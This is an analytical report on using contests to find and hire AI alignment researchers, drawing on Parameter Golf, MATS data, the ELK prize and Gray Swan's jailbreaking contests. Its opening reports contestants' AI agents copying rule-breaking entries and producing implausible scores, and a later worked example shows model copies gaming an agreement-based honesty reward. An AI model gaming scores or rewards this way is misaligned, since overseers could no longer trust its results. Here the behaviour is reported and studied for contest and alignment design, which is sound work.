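Agents copied mistakes as well as good ideas. OpenAI found that when an entry broke the rules and scored unusually well, other contestants' agents sometimes adopted its method and developed it further. OpenAI's *Pull requests* (2026), the public list of submissions, shows two implausible scores from 27 March, 0.0881 and 0.00000035. At the second score, a gigabyte of text would take up 44 bytes. No model can predict unseen text that well, so the program must have miscalculated its score or used the answers in some way.

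The difference between legal and illegal methods was small. One entry that OpenAI praised let the model keep learning during the test, but only from passages on which it had already been scored. Letting it learn from a passage before being scored on it would have been cheating. An agent told only to lower the score has no reason to avoid this, and its owner may not notice.

At the busiest times, hundreds of submissions arrived in a day. OpenAI could not inspect them all by hand, so it built a triage bot with Codex, its coding agent, to flag entries for people to review. Staff still reproduced every result on the main leaderboard. Although scoring was automatic, checking whether the scores were real took much of the work that judging would have taken.

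OpenAI also ran a track for unusual ideas, where staff cared less about the score than about whether an approach was technically interesting. They picked 15 favourites, including models that don't write text from left to right. Their top three were not necessarily the best performers. Half the entries on this track's leaderboard still beat the baseline, and the best scored 1.12.

This track seems to be a better guide to a person's research ability than the main leaderboard. Agents are good at tuning a method that already works, so a high place on the leaderboard may owe a lot to automated tuning. Choosing a strange idea that turns out to be worth trying is harder to delegate, at least for now. The drawback is that results depend on the judges' taste, as they do for research proposals, though here the judges can also run the code.

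Some contestants showed abilities that neither track scored, so a recruiter who reads only the rankings would miss them. One contestant and their coding agent published running updates that explained the leading methods to everyone else. Another built a 30-second test of whether a rented machine was working properly and shared it with competitors.

OpenAI called the contest "a meaningful talent discovery surface" but gave no number of interviews or hires. Its article came out before the planned June hiring, and neither Runpod nor The Decoder reports how many people OpenAI eventually hired. The contest terms described the leaderboard as being for entertainment only and left any opportunities to OpenAI's discretion. Recruiters can therefore choose an interesting entrant in 80th place over a less interesting one in fifth, but strong people may be less willing to spend six weeks on a contest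 that promises so little.

### Keeping a task informative

An organiser whose task an agent can solve has five main responses, each of which gives something up.

| Response | What it preserves | What it gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban AI | A measure of unaided skill, and the use of older tasks | Resemblance to a job done with AI, and trust in any score from home |
| Allow AI | Resemblance to the job, and freedom from policing | Knowledge of who did the work |
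| Raise the bar above what AI achieves | The existing task and automatic marking | All information about people below the bar |
| Make the task unfamiliar | A short test with automatic marking | Resemblance to the job |
| Lengthen the task | Depth and realism | Speed, and entrants with little free time |

Employers have mostly chosen bans. Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) tells applicants not to use AI in take-home tests or live interviews unless the company says otherwise. TechSpot cites a ZipRecruiter survey of 1,500 employers, around 70% of whom had moved skills tests to supervised or in-person sessions to keep AI out. Supervision can keep a question usable even after AI models can beat it. Anthropic still uses a question Hume wrote for live interviews in 2023, although two successive Claude models beat its two parts. Hume rejected a ban for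 the take-home test partly because it would be hard to enforce, and the mass disqualifications at RITSEC suggest he was right.

Employers who allow AI can recover some of the lost information by watching how people use it. *A proposal* (Seldo, 2026) reports that Canva has replaced an interview on computer science fundamentals with one in which candidates must use AI, that Meta has done the same with one of its two on-site coding interviews, and that Google is trying something similar. The organizers of an open contest can't watch every entrant work, but they could ask all entrants for logs of their conversations with their agents and read the finalists' logs.

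Anthropic raised the threshold for its public challenge, but Hume decided against doing so for the timed test. People spend about half of the two hours understanding the problem, and by then Claude is far ahead. Anyone trying to guide it would always be catching up, and the best strategy might be just to watch. The higher threshold worked better without a time limit, but only until the next good model came out. An organiser who sets a fixed threshold should expect to replace it every few months. The alternative is to invite a fixed number of people from the top of the ranking.

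An unfamiliar task can show who did the work, but not whether the skill it tests still matters. According to Hume, performance engineers at Anthropic now spend their time on difficult debugging, designing systems, checking that they are correct, and simplifying Claude's code. This work is not much like a puzzle with ten instructions. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) finds that the company's hiring managers increasingly value autonomy and judgement over technical knowledge and implementation. It also finds that a smaller share of technical hires are junior, so there are fewer openings for the kind of graduate the company used to find through the take-home test.

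One of those managers went further and stopped giving coding interviews to candidates for his own team, as he announced in October 2026 in *Hunger beats tenure* (Rieseberg, 2026). He had found them a weak but useful predictor, but now sees engineers succeed regardless of how well they do on such tests. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because people on his team had presumably done well enough in a coding interview to be hired, and this restriction of range would hide much of any relationship between interview scores and success on the job. His stronger reason is that Claude is now better at the small exercises he used to set. For now, according to TechSpot, he looks through CVs and portfolios for prototypes that show taste and clear thinking. This favours people who have had the time to build something, and an AI agent may have built much of it.

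Lengthening a task helps only if people keep their advantage over AI for the extra time. Hume believed in January that they did, but Fable 5's four-hour run makes that doubtful for his original problem. Extra time also rewards people who can keep software running. In *Auto-research with codex*, sankalp describes making more than 1,500 submissions in 14 days, or over 100 a day, to a similar contest in speeding up code, despite never having worked in the field. Paradigm allows ten submissions a day per account, which limits this kind of search without shortening the contest.

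An internship is the longest version of the test, showing how someone works with AI over months on problems that matter to the employer. Seldo reports that Shopify has expanded its internship programme from about 100 people a year to over 1,000, and that Cloudflare set a goal of 1,111 interns for 2026. Few AI safety organisations could run internships on a similar scale, because their senior staff already lack the time to supervise the people they have.

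Seldo suggests leaving the problem vague. Each candidate would question a language model playing a customer, work out what the customer really needs, and then use a second model to build it. Every candidate would face the same customer, and no staff member would have to play the part. Nobody has shown that this predicts good work. In an unsupervised contest, an entrant could also evade the test by getting a third model to ask the questions.

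## Designing for the abilities alignment research needs

A contest for alignment researchers should test the abilities the work requires, but these vary from job to job, and there is little hard data on which matter most. The best evidence comes from MATS, which has interviewed employers and compared applicants' scores with the ratings mentors later gave them.

### What research leads look for

In the interviews of late 2025, MATS found that technical organisations mostly wanted "iterators", who run experiments quickly within an existing research agenda. Most expected "connectors", who open up new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years as AI takes over routine experiments. The report's author wrote in the comments that AI companies still hire iterators but increasingly want ones with exceptional research taste. By research taste, the interviewees meant choosing promising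 directions, keeping projects to a sensible size and setting priorities without constant guidance.

Theoretical roles depend most on research taste, because theorists can't run an experiment to learn that an idea won't work. Experimental roles also need speed. According to MATS's mentor page *Arthur Conmy*, for the winter 2027 cohort, Conmy finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone from scratch to work fast. A mentor can therefore supply some of the taste a junior experimenter lacks.

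Engineering jobs at AI companies involve making a product less harmful without making it worse at coding, following instructions or stating facts. The people MATS interviewed said that this takes years of industry experience and that companies rely heavily on their own engineers to fill these jobs, so an open contest is unlikely to lead to one. The interviews gave no separate account of red-teaming jobs, but Gray Swan demands thorough reports in its advertisement, which suggests that finding flaws is only part of the job.

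Even within experimental work, mentors want different skills. MATS (2026) found that interpretability mentors gave most weight to mathematics and research skills, while mentors working on the control and oversight of AI systems favoured software engineering and soft skills. A single ranking of contestants would therefore serve neither group well.

Coding speed seems to be a poor guide to who will do best. MATS gave applicants to three cohorts a timed coding test. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that a randomly chosen successful applicant outscored a randomly chosen unsuccessful one 70% to 78% of the time. But among the 198 fellows with both a test score and a mentor's rating, the correlations between the two were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02 for the three cohorts. These correlations cover only people admitted partly on their test scores, so they could hide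 a real relationship among all applicants, as in the Google example. They are a reason to stop ranking strong candidates by coding speed, but not to admit people who can't code.

Other information from the applications helped only a little in predicting mentors' ratings. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combined several features and accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in the three cohorts. Each figure is based on fewer than 70 fellows, and fitting several predictors to so few people overstates how well they predict. Mentors also tended to rate a fellow high or low on everything. One overall factor accounted for 60–70% of the variation, so the ratings can't show which ability made the difference.

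### Whether talent carries over from fields with quick feedback

In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay published by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that funders could not buy good alignment research by hiring stars from other fields. He reasoned that these people made their names in fields where anyone can quickly tell a good result from a bad one, and that they may do worse without that signal. They also chose fields where their talent would show, which may not be where it was most needed. And whatever abilities alignment research requires are rare, so most of these stars probably lack them.

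Yudkowsky thinks paying newcomers $5 million each would not help, because neither they nor the funders could tell good alignment work from bad. He concedes that very talented people have better odds of doing good work than a random person, especially if they are in their twenties, are truly interested, and have done the reading. He would have slightly more hope in a credible promise of large rewards for good work once it is done.

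The point about rarity is strong even if talent carries over well between fields. Suppose one researcher in 1,000 has the abilities alignment research needs, and a star from another field is 20 times as likely to have them. Then 98% of stars lack them, and if funders paid each star $5 million, they would spend $250 million for every one who has them. This is a good reason to run a cheap trial before offering a large salary, but it doesn't show that recruiting from among these stars is a mistake.

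The point about feedback applies better to hacking and jailbreaking contests than to research mathematics, where people can work for years without knowing whether an approach will succeed. Other mathematicians can check a proof once it is finished, but alignment researchers sometimes cannot tell whether their finished work has succeeded, because a safeguard that has worked on every model so far may still fail on a more capable one.

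Some evidence supports the claim that general ability transfers. Olympiad scores, earned in hours, predicted research careers in mathematics years later, with a correlation of about 0.27. This shows that ability can transfer from work with quick feedback to work with slow feedback, though only within mathematics. Sam Marks moved from number theory to leading a safety team at Anthropic, but one success can't show how many other number theorists would do the same.

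Others replied that nobody had seriously tried. Colbourn (2023), in *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money*, suggested paying people such as Fields medallists perhaps $5 million for a year's work on alignment. He accepted that Yudkowsky might be right, but thought the field should test the claim. He had already looked privately for an organisation to run the scheme and found none.

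In 2022 a LessWrong user called P. drafted an email inviting Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, to work on alignment. P. quoted Yudkowsky as saying that he would gladly pay Tao, but that advisers always told him money could not get people at that level to work on problems that didn't interest them. Yudkowsky added that offers had not worked particularly well with university professors either. A reader pointed out that one prominent mathematician had left MIT for a hedge fund, and that Huawei had hired four Fields medallists. Colbourn notes that the four kept working close to their old subjects. After a serious offer, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson did change subject, joining OpenAI for a year to work on alignment. These cases show that offers can persuade some people to move, but they don't show whether those people then do good alignment research.

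A more recent case is Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and announced that he was leaving the University of Toronto to work on AI safety at OpenAI. 量子位's *新晋菲尔兹奖得主，当天宣布加入OpenAI* (2026) reports that he had won two IMO gold medals, one with a perfect score. Rieger's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* (2026) reports that one machine-learning professor compared the move to hiring Lionel Messi as a project manager. Tsimerman is 38, but otherwise fits Yudkowsky's concession well. The year before, he had co-written a paper on how AI could kill most or all of humanity. A few months is too short to judge his alignment research.

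The disagreement depends largely on whether anyone can recognise good alignment work. A revised version of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, last updated in May 2025, drops the passage about stars but says the field could not recognise real progress if it happened. If that were entirely true, no contest could find the right people. The claim seems too strong, because the counterexamples in the ELK contest show that researchers can often establish that a proposal fails. A fatal flaw is easier to recognise than a solution, so a contest can more safely reward people for finding flaws.

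To test the rest of the argument, a funder could offer the same three-month trial to 30 medallists and 30 ordinary applicants, give both groups the same introduction to the field, and have judges mark the work with names removed.

### Eight design choices

The table gives the likely effects of each choice. "Guess" means the reasoning seems sound but there is no direct evidence that the choice improves selection.

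| Choice | Selects for | Loses | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delay or withhold feedback | Judging one's own progress | People who need encouragement to continue | Guess |
| Use an unfamiliar subject | Fast learning | Specialists whose strength is depth | Guess, with one encouraging case |
| Ask for flaws in one's own proposal | Self-criticism | Inventive people who rely on others for criticism | Guess |
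| Give marks for stated uncertainty | Knowing how much one knows | People who have never put numbers on their beliefs | Guess |
| Require written reasoning | Clear thinking and research taste | Weak writers and people writing in a second language | Some evidence |
| Discuss the entry live | Understanding one's own work | Nervous speakers and people in distant time zones | Indirect evidence |
| Use teams instead of solo work | Cooperation | People who do their best work alone | Guess |
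| End with a paid trial | Steady work on real problems | People who can't take leave | Employers' opinions and indirect evidence |

An organiser can easily withhold feedback by hiding the scores until the end. But someone with a job and children may not risk a weekend on a contest without knowing how they are doing. As a compromise, the organiser can confirm that an entry follows the rules without commenting on its quality.

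An unfamiliar subject reduces the advantage of people who already know the field, and can also make a task harder for AI. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, has asked applicants to his MATS group to spend about 12 hours on an interpretability research problem. He says five of his eight fellows in one cohort had barely worked on interpretability before, and they did very well. But an unfamiliar subject may put people off. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that looked into large alignment prizes in 2022, relays a report from earlier AI safety prizes that more people took part when the topic was close to mainstream research.

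Entrants who are asked to criticise their own proposals can plant a harmless flaw and then "discover" it. Judges can prevent this by writing down the most serious flaw they see before reading the entrant's criticism. They then give the marks to entrants who found the same flaw or a worse one.

Stated uncertainty needs a scoring rule that makes honesty pay. A common one asks for a probability p that an answer is right and charges a penalty of (1 − p)² if it is right and p² if it is wrong. Someone who is right 70% of the time and says so has an average penalty of

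0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21,

whereas claiming certainty every time costs 0.30 on average. On a single answer, though, the person who claims certainty still has the lower penalty 70% of the time. Over 20 independent answers this happens only about 4% of the time, so the rule suits many short questions better than one long proposal.

MATS tested written reasoning in its summer 2026 round by asking 393 applicants to evaluate an imaginary research direction, as a test of research taste. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* finds that an applicant ranked by at least one mentor outscored an unranked applicant 63% of the time. The score MATS had already calculated from their applications did about as well, at 62%, and the two scores were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.03). If both scores follow bell curves, the best combination of them would order such pairs correctly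 about 68% of the time. However, the mentors may have used the test results in their rankings, and the analysis appeared before they could rate anyone's work.

The test also shows why writing done at home isn't enough on its own. The 24 people MATS flagged for misusing AI averaged 64.2, almost the same as the 64.4 average for applicants in the top grade. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* bars applicants from using language models to write any part of an application unless a test or form allows it.

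A live discussion makes it harder for finalists to pass off someone else's reasoning as their own. The closest evidence is for structured interviews, which predict job performance much better than unstructured ones. Interviewers should therefore ask every finalist the same opening questions and score the answers with a common guide, even though each finalist has written about a different idea.

Nanda's selection process includes solo and team work. Applicants do the first task alone. DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) describes a five-week online programme for about 32 of them, after which some continue to the full fellowship. In the previous round, the programme ended with a two-week research sprint in pairs, and the results largely decided who continued. If entrants choose their own partners, people with good contacts have an advantage. An organiser could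 assign partners and change them halfway, which would also help show who contributed what.

Employers differ on how long trials should be. Some of the people MATS interviewed said that three-month fellowships often can't distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. Others suggested four-week trials only for hiring, which could screen four to five times as many candidates but would produce less research. Both can be right, because supervision hides a lack of independence no matter how long the trial lasts. A four-week trial with little guidance may test independence better than three months with a helpful mentor. MATS ends selection for a residency starting in early 2027 with an interview or a paid work test.

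### Skill without concern for safety

None of these choices tests why someone wants the job. Motivation matters more in research, where people choose much of what they work on, than in a job with narrow tasks and a manager who checks them. A researcher who doesn't care about safety may end up working on whatever is most interesting or easiest to publish. Conmy's page says it helps if fellows want to use interpretability for safety.

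In the three MATS cohorts that took the coding test, fellows with higher scores tended to get lower marks for commitment to the programme's mission (correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14). Strong coders could care less about safety, or selection alone could have produced the pattern, if weaker coders got in because of their strong commitment.

A contest can also contribute to capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful. Colbourn considers this a significant risk of his own proposal. A Rethink Priorities author warns that people who work on hard problems about advanced AI without understanding the danger might open up harmful lines of research, but is unsure how to prevent this. Leaving alignment out of the task description would avoid spreading alarming ideas, but might leave entrants excited about powerful AI and unaware of the risks. Even a harmless task gives winners a credential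 they can use to seek work at any AI company.

However, people this able already have offers from AI companies, and a contest may be the first place they hear the arguments about AI safety. Screening for concern at the start would exclude the outsiders a talent search is meant to reach. MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, though it doesn't say how many of the rest work on capabilities. Even if all of them did, the programme would do more harm than good only if each of them did over three times as much harm as each safety worker did good. This assumes that all the safety jobs are useful and that MATS changed every alum's career. A contest that ignored motive would probably lead a smaller share of the people it found into safety work.

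Organisers can lower the risk by choosing the task carefully. Looking for flaws in a method of overseeing AI teaches people less about building stronger models than Parameter Golf, whose whole aim was a better-trained model. Organisers can also share finalists' names only with safety teams.

The best time to ask about motive is probably the last stage, when outsiders have had time to read and think. MATS found that scoring applicants' explanations of how their work would help was an effective screen that took little effort, but warned against trusting it blindly. Applicants can learn what to say, so work they did before it could get them a job, such as Tsimerman's paper, is more convincing evidence of motive.

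### A contest for a theoretical researcher

Suppose a small organisation wants to hire one theoretical researcher and expects 400 entrants. It could use an untested combination of three stages, with AI allowed except in live discussions.

The first stage is an open online round that tests whether people can find the flaw in a plausible idea. Entrants get 20 proposed rules for training an honest AI model, some of which work. For each rule, they either give a numerical counterexample, which a program can check, or say they think the rule works. They also state how confident they are, and they see no scores until the end.

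A simple example of such a rule is to ask two copies of a model the same yes-or-no question separately and reward them with 1 point if they agree, on the theory that the truth is the easiest thing to agree on. Suppose the true answer is yes half the time, and each copy independently gets it right 90% of the time. Honest copies agree with probability

0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

Copies that always say yes agree every time, so the rule rewards them more. A current AI model would find this flaw at once, so the flaws in the real rules would have to be much harder to find. Even then, the round would be only a rough filter, and the organisation should keep about 60 contestants after it.

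The second stage tests whether entrants can propose a solution and criticise it. Each person writes up to 1,000 words proposing a repair to one of the flawed rules, followed by the strongest objection to that repair. In the example, someone might subtract the rate at which the copies agree when they answer different questions. Copies that always say yes would then score 1 − 1 = 0, and honest copies would score 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32. But the copies could instead say yes only when a question has an even number of letters. If half the questions do, these copies would score 1 − 0.50 = 0.50, again more than honest ones. An entrant who finds this objection has shown more ability than one who only proposes the repair.

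The best 15 then have a half-hour discussion in which the judges change the problem. They might say that the overseer knows the true answer to one question in ten, and ask how large a bonus for getting those questions right would make honesty pay. The copies can't tell which questions these are. Honest copies get 90% of them right, and copies that count letters get 50%, so a bonus of b has to satisfy

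0.32 + 0.1 × 0.9b > 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.5b,

which means b must be more than 4.5 points. A good candidate might add that this compares only two strategies, and that a third could still beat honesty.

The last stage is a four-week paid trial for six people, or eight weeks part-time for those who can't leave a job. It tests research taste and the ability to work without feedback. Each finalist chooses a problem within a broad area. For the first half, the supervisor answers factual questions but gives no opinion on whether the work is promising. Halfway through, the supervisor raises the strongest objection they can find, and the finalist has to answer it, change the project or drop it. Someone who drops a bad idea and can explain why may be a better hire than someone who finishes a proof of something unimportant.

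## From scoreboard to job, and what it costs

A contest fills a job only if someone with a high score is eligible, did the work themselves and wants the job. That person usually also has to pass an interview, and perhaps a trial. Organisers lose capable people at each of these steps, often for reasons unrelated to ability.

### Where high scorers drop out

Eligibility rules exclude some people before they start. For Parameter Golf, OpenAI admitted only adults who lived where it supports its developer service (apart from Argentina and Brazil) and who were not on a sanctions list. It also barred anyone whose entry would break their employer's policies. A 17-year-old olympiad medallist therefore couldn't enter, and neither could an engineer whose contract forbids outside projects. OpenAI also told entrants in the terms that it would use their data to consider them for jobs, which is a clause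 worth copying in any talent search.

An employer also has to know who the high scorer is. One winner of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) ELK prize received $10,000 and asked to remain anonymous, so other employers who read the list of winners couldn't contact that person.

Work permit requirements can rule out otherwise qualified people. OpenAI's *Research Scientist / Research Engineer*, an advertisement for a group of early-career researchers, lists top or novel performance in an OpenAI challenge as a preferred qualification, alongside olympiad results. OpenAI also asks that applicants have permission to work in the United States by the start date, 3 June 2026. Parameter Golf closed on 30 April, which left 34 days for interviews, an offer and a visa. OpenAI reviewed applications as they came in, so strong entrants could have applied before the contest closed, but someone abroad whose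 best idea came in the last week had little chance of starting on time.

People from around the world enter Gray Swan's jailbreaking contests, but Gray Swan's *Red Team Engineer*, an advertisement for a remote job, rules out visa sponsorship and relocation. Contractors can often work from their own countries, which may be one reason so many of the people the company had taken on from its contests by mid-2025 were contractors. There were ten or more by Gray Swan's own figures, and Croft counted nine out of 14.

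Some high scorers don't want a new job. The security engineer at a games company whom Forbes profiled jailbroke models for fun at first, and says he has never fully supported AI. Organisers may not commit to hiring, either. *Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship 2024* (Dziemian, 2024) promised the winners of Gray Swan's first contest "priority consideration" for jobs and internships, which is of little use if there are no vacancies.

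Small losses at each step add up. Suppose an organiser contacts 20 high scorers. Of these, 90% did their own work, 70% of those can legally take the job, 60% of the remainder want it, half pass the interview, half of those pass a trial, and 80% accept an offer. The expected number of hires is

20 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.5.

In this example, two-thirds of the people who could do the job are not hired because they lack a work permit, aren't interested or refuse the offer. The percentages are invented, because no organiser of an AI safety contest has published real ones. An organiser could avoid some of this loss by using the entry form to ask whether people have a work permit and want a job, then looking further down the ranking to replace those who are unavailable.

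### The hires on record

DrivenData has run data science contests for more than a decade, many of them for public bodies and charities. Lipstein's *Life beyond the leaderboard* reviews what happened after them. The most common outcome he describes is that somebody put a winning model to use. He names one hire under talent discovery, Solatorio, a data scientist from the Philippines who came fifth among 2,300 participants in a contest to predict poverty from household surveys. The World Bank's data group, which was behind the contest, hired him, and he had worked there for seven years when Lipstein wrote.

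The Bank had offered a bonus award for the best entrant from any of 84 poorer countries, and Solatorio won it. Without the bonus, he might have gone unnoticed below the top three. An AI safety organisation could offer a similar award for the best entrant with no previous work in the field. But Lipstein gives no total for hires and says that tracing what follows a contest takes years and effort, so we can't tell from this one success how often contests lead to jobs.

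The table collects the available figures, including those from contests described earlier.

| Contest | Size | Hires by the organiser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gray Swan's contests to mid-2025 | 631 people in 2024, almost 2,000 in spring 2025 | 14 in Croft's count |
| DrivenData's poverty contest | 2,300 people | 1 named, no total |
| *Daily Telegraph* crossword, 1942 | 25 people | 4 in one account, no total in another |
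| ELK prize | 197 proposals | No figure published; one winner later joined ARC |
| OpenAI's red-teaming challenge, 2025 | More than 5,900 people | No figure published |
| Parameter Golf | More than 1,000 people | No figure published |

AI Alignment Awards has not published how many of its entrants found jobs. Anthropic's take-home test has the best hiring record in this field. It helped fill most of a team, but it was a private test for people who had already applied.

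Gray Swan's is the only substantial count of hires. By June 2025 the company had paid contestants more than $370,000, or about $26,000 for each of the 14 hires in Croft's count. That figure overstates what the company spent to find them, because AI developers sponsor the prizes in return for information about their models' weaknesses, but it leaves out staff time. Gray Swan runs contests all year and has similar paid work, so it can wait for someone to do well repeatedly and then offer them a small contract. An organisation with one contest and one vacancy can't do this.

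### What the organiser pays for

Prizes are the most visible cost, and organisers don't always keep to the budget. In *AI alignment prize winners and next round*, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano announced that they had tripled the first round's prize money from $5,000 to $15,000 because the entries were much better than they had hoped. Running costs are harder to find. Open Philanthropy granted AI Alignment Awards $75,000 over 18 months for its contest on the shutdown problem. The project's two contests together paid out $66,000, so if it spent the whole grant, at least $9,000 went on something other than prizes. A Rethink Priorities author, working quickly and with little confidence, allowed for running costs of ten times the prize money in a $1 million pilot.

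Testing takes longer than organisers expect. Hilton and colleagues had the contest company AIcrowd host ARC's 2026 contest on estimating a network's average output, and they thank one person for testing and another for operational support. Entrants still found a computing limit set too low, a function missing from the marking server, a timer that counted time spent moving data, and two documents with different scoring rules. ARC had planned a warm-up round where such faults could surface before the main prizes were at stake. A warm-up round matters even more in a talent search, because good people may leave after an afternoon of dealing with a broken server.

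Some of the labor and computing for a contest can come from people and companies other than the organizer. Durner reports that jurors from leading AI companies volunteered their time for OpenAI's red-teaming challenge, so their work may not appear in any contest budget. For Parameter Golf, Runpod (2026) offered up to $1 million in computing credits. Each attempt used eight chips for ten minutes, or 1.33 chip-hours. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, a run costs $4, and the full million would pay for 250,000 runs, or 250 for each of 1,000 participants. The credits let people without money experiment, but also let their agents produce more entries for OpenAI to check.

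The next table compares what several contests spent per entry or per person.

| Contest | Prizes or computing | Divided by | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ELK prize | $274,000 | 197 proposals | $1,390 |
| OpenAI's red-teaming challenge | $500,000 | about 600 entries | $830 |
| AI Alignment Awards | $66,000 | 118 submissions | $560 |
| Gray Swan, 2025 | $171,800 | almost 2,000 participants | $86 |
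| Gray Swan, 2024 | $40,000 | 631 participants | $63 |
| Parameter Golf | up to $1 million in computing | more than 1,000 participants | up to $1,000 |

Much of the cost gap between proposal contests and jailbreaking contests comes from counting different things. OpenAI's red-teaming challenge cost $830 per entry but only $85 per participant, because most people who joined never submitted anything. The 2024 jailbreaking championship cost just $4 per jailbreak if the $40,000 is divided by the 10,000 jailbreaks that Gray Swan says contestants submitted. None of these figures shows whether a contest was good value for hiring, because they count submissions and participants whether or not anyone would hire the people involved.

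### Cost per extra hire

A better measure divides the whole cost by the number of people whom the organiser would not otherwise have hired:

cost per extra hire = (F + P + N·h·w)/H.

Here F is the fixed cost, P is the money paid to entrants, N is the number of entries, h is the average staff hours spent on each entry, w is the cost of a staff hour, and H is the number of extra hires.

The contest for a theoretical researcher outlined in the previous section has 400 entrants in an automatically marked first round, 60 short proposals, 15 live discussions and six paid trials. The table assumes that an hour of senior staff time costs $150.

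| Item | Assumption | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing the problems | 100 hours | $15,000 |
| Testing, including against current AI models | 40 hours | $6,000 |
| Platform and computing | Flat sum | $10,000 |
| Publicity | Flat sum | $8,000 |
| Legal terms | Flat sum | $5,000 |
| Prizes | Flat sum | $20,000 |
| Pay for trials | 6 people, 4 weeks, $2,000 a week | $48,000 |
| Cheating checks | 60 people, half an hour each | $4,500 |
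| Judging proposals | 60 proposals, 1 hour each | $9,000 |
| Live discussions | 15 people, 2 judges, 1 hour each with preparation | $4,500 |
| Supervising trials | 6 people, 10 hours each | $9,000 |
| Feedback | 60 people, 20 minutes each | $3,000 |

The fixed cost is $44,000 and payments to entrants come to $68,000. Staff spend 200 hours on reviewing, which is half an hour per entrant, so the total is

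$44,000 + $68,000 + 400 × 0.5 × $150 = $142,000.

If the organisation hires one person it could not have found otherwise, finding that person costs $142,000. If there was an even chance that an ordinary advertisement would have produced someone as good, the expected number of extra hires (H) is 0.5 and the cost per extra hire doubles to $284,000. Suppose two other finalists also get safety jobs elsewhere, and each had an even chance of doing so without the contest. Counting them raises H to 1.5 and lowers the cost per extra hire across the field to about $95,000.

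The estimate depends much more on H than on anything in the budget. Cancelling the feedback would save $3,000, or 2%. Passing the names of good finalists to other safety organisations, with their consent, could cut the cost per extra hire by two-thirds. Having a senior researcher spend an hour on each entrant's proposal, instead of reviewing only 60, would add $51,000. That is a good reason to keep an automatic first round unless AI agents have made it useless.

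Reading time is a small part of the cost when prizes are large. If ARC spent an hour on each of the 197 ELK proposals, reading them cost about $30,000 at the same rate, on top of $274,000 in prizes. If the contest raised the chance that Jacob Hilton would join ARC by 20 percentage points, and we count only him, the cost per extra hire would be about $1.5 million. Hardly anyone would run a contest at that cost just to hire people, but ARC also had other reasons.

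### The entrants' time

Holden Karnofsky estimated that he spent 20 to 30 hours on ELK. He spent about half of that time reading ARC's report, looking for counterexamples and getting comments on a first batch of rough ideas, and the rest on the proposals themselves.

The number of people who entered is uncertain, but the Alignment Research Center received its first 30 proposals from 25 people. At that rate, all 197 proposals would have come from about 164 people. If each person spent 25 hours on average, the total was 4,100 hours, or about two years of full-time work. The prizes would then average $67 an hour, which is decent pay, but more than 70% of the proposals won nothing.

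The time Karnofsky spent may be far from typical. His limited technical training would have slowed him down, but his earlier talks with Christiano would have helped. His proposals were also good enough for a prize, and people who gave up early probably spent much less time. He did some of his thinking on walks and counted much of the time as leisure, so the hours were less of a burden for him than they would be for a parent who had to pay for childcare. One reader of the AI Alignment Prize results had not entered because winning seemed to take about a month of work, which was impossible alongside a job.

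Essay prizes in other fields put similar demands on people. After Open Philanthropy ran a contest for ideas on new causes to fund, a commenter guessed that each of 143 entries had taken about 27 hours to research and write and 1.4 hours to judge, or about 19 hours of entrants' work for each hour of judging. One team spent about 220 hours on its entry and received an honourable mention worth $500, or $2.27 an hour. Any entry made in good faith earned $200, so the team would have earned $10 an hour if it had spent 20 hours writing up its existing notes.

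That team was doing the research for its job anyway and could reuse most of the writing. But a contest that pays best for minimal effort is a poor way to see what people can do. A member of the team proposed taking $2,500 from each of the four top prizes and using the $10,000 to double the 20 honourable mentions to $1,000. A talent search could go further and pay everyone who reaches its second round a fixed sum for their time. Paying $300 to each of 60 people would add $18,000 to the cost estimated above, and might retain some good people who can't work unpaid.

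### Why prizes fail

Peter Wildeford, who worked at Rethink Priorities, lists several ways prizes fail. Many prizes have an expected payout too small to be worth an entrant's time. Even when the expected payout is good, people can't pay rent with a 15% chance of $10,000, and some can't afford to work for weeks before finding out whether they have won. Organisers also tend to think they have explained what they want when they haven't, and entrants have to trust the judges to assess them as promised.

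He suggests working out what an entrant can expect to earn, adding milestones and more small prizes, giving promising teams upfront money, and spending more time explaining the criteria. He also sees advantages in prizes, because finished work is easier to judge than a plan, and a contest lets people who would not look impressive on paper show what they can do.

One commenter wanted a contest's criteria to be as vague as possible, arguing that people will compromise their unexpected ideas to fit the rules. For hiring, Wildeford's advice seems better in the first round, where people need to know what counts as a good answer, while vague criteria suit a later round, where choosing the question is part of the test.

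Fear of embarrassment also keeps people out. Another commenter was more likely to enter when few people would see the result, because the damage to their reputation from publishing something poor could outweigh the prize. Someone with no reputation in the field may instead want the publicity. An organiser can satisfy both by keeping entries private and asking people who submit good ones whether they want to publish.

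Prizes may also reward people for work they would have done anyway. One online forum stopped giving regular awards for good posts because few winners said the awards made them want to write more, even when the organisers asked directly. This matters less in a talent search, which can succeed by finding someone who was already doing good work, as long as employers hadn't already noticed them.

The main reply to these criticisms is that a contest does more than pick winners. Karnofsky argued in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* that ELK was an unusually good way into alignment research, because it asked for only a single move and gave examples to learn from. He thought he understood the problem well enough to "nitpick" the report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). One entrant who didn't win commented under ARC's first-round results that they had mostly pursued ideas that led nowhere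 but had learned "a few basics of modern ML". A prize can also draw attention to a neglected problem, even among researchers who never enter.

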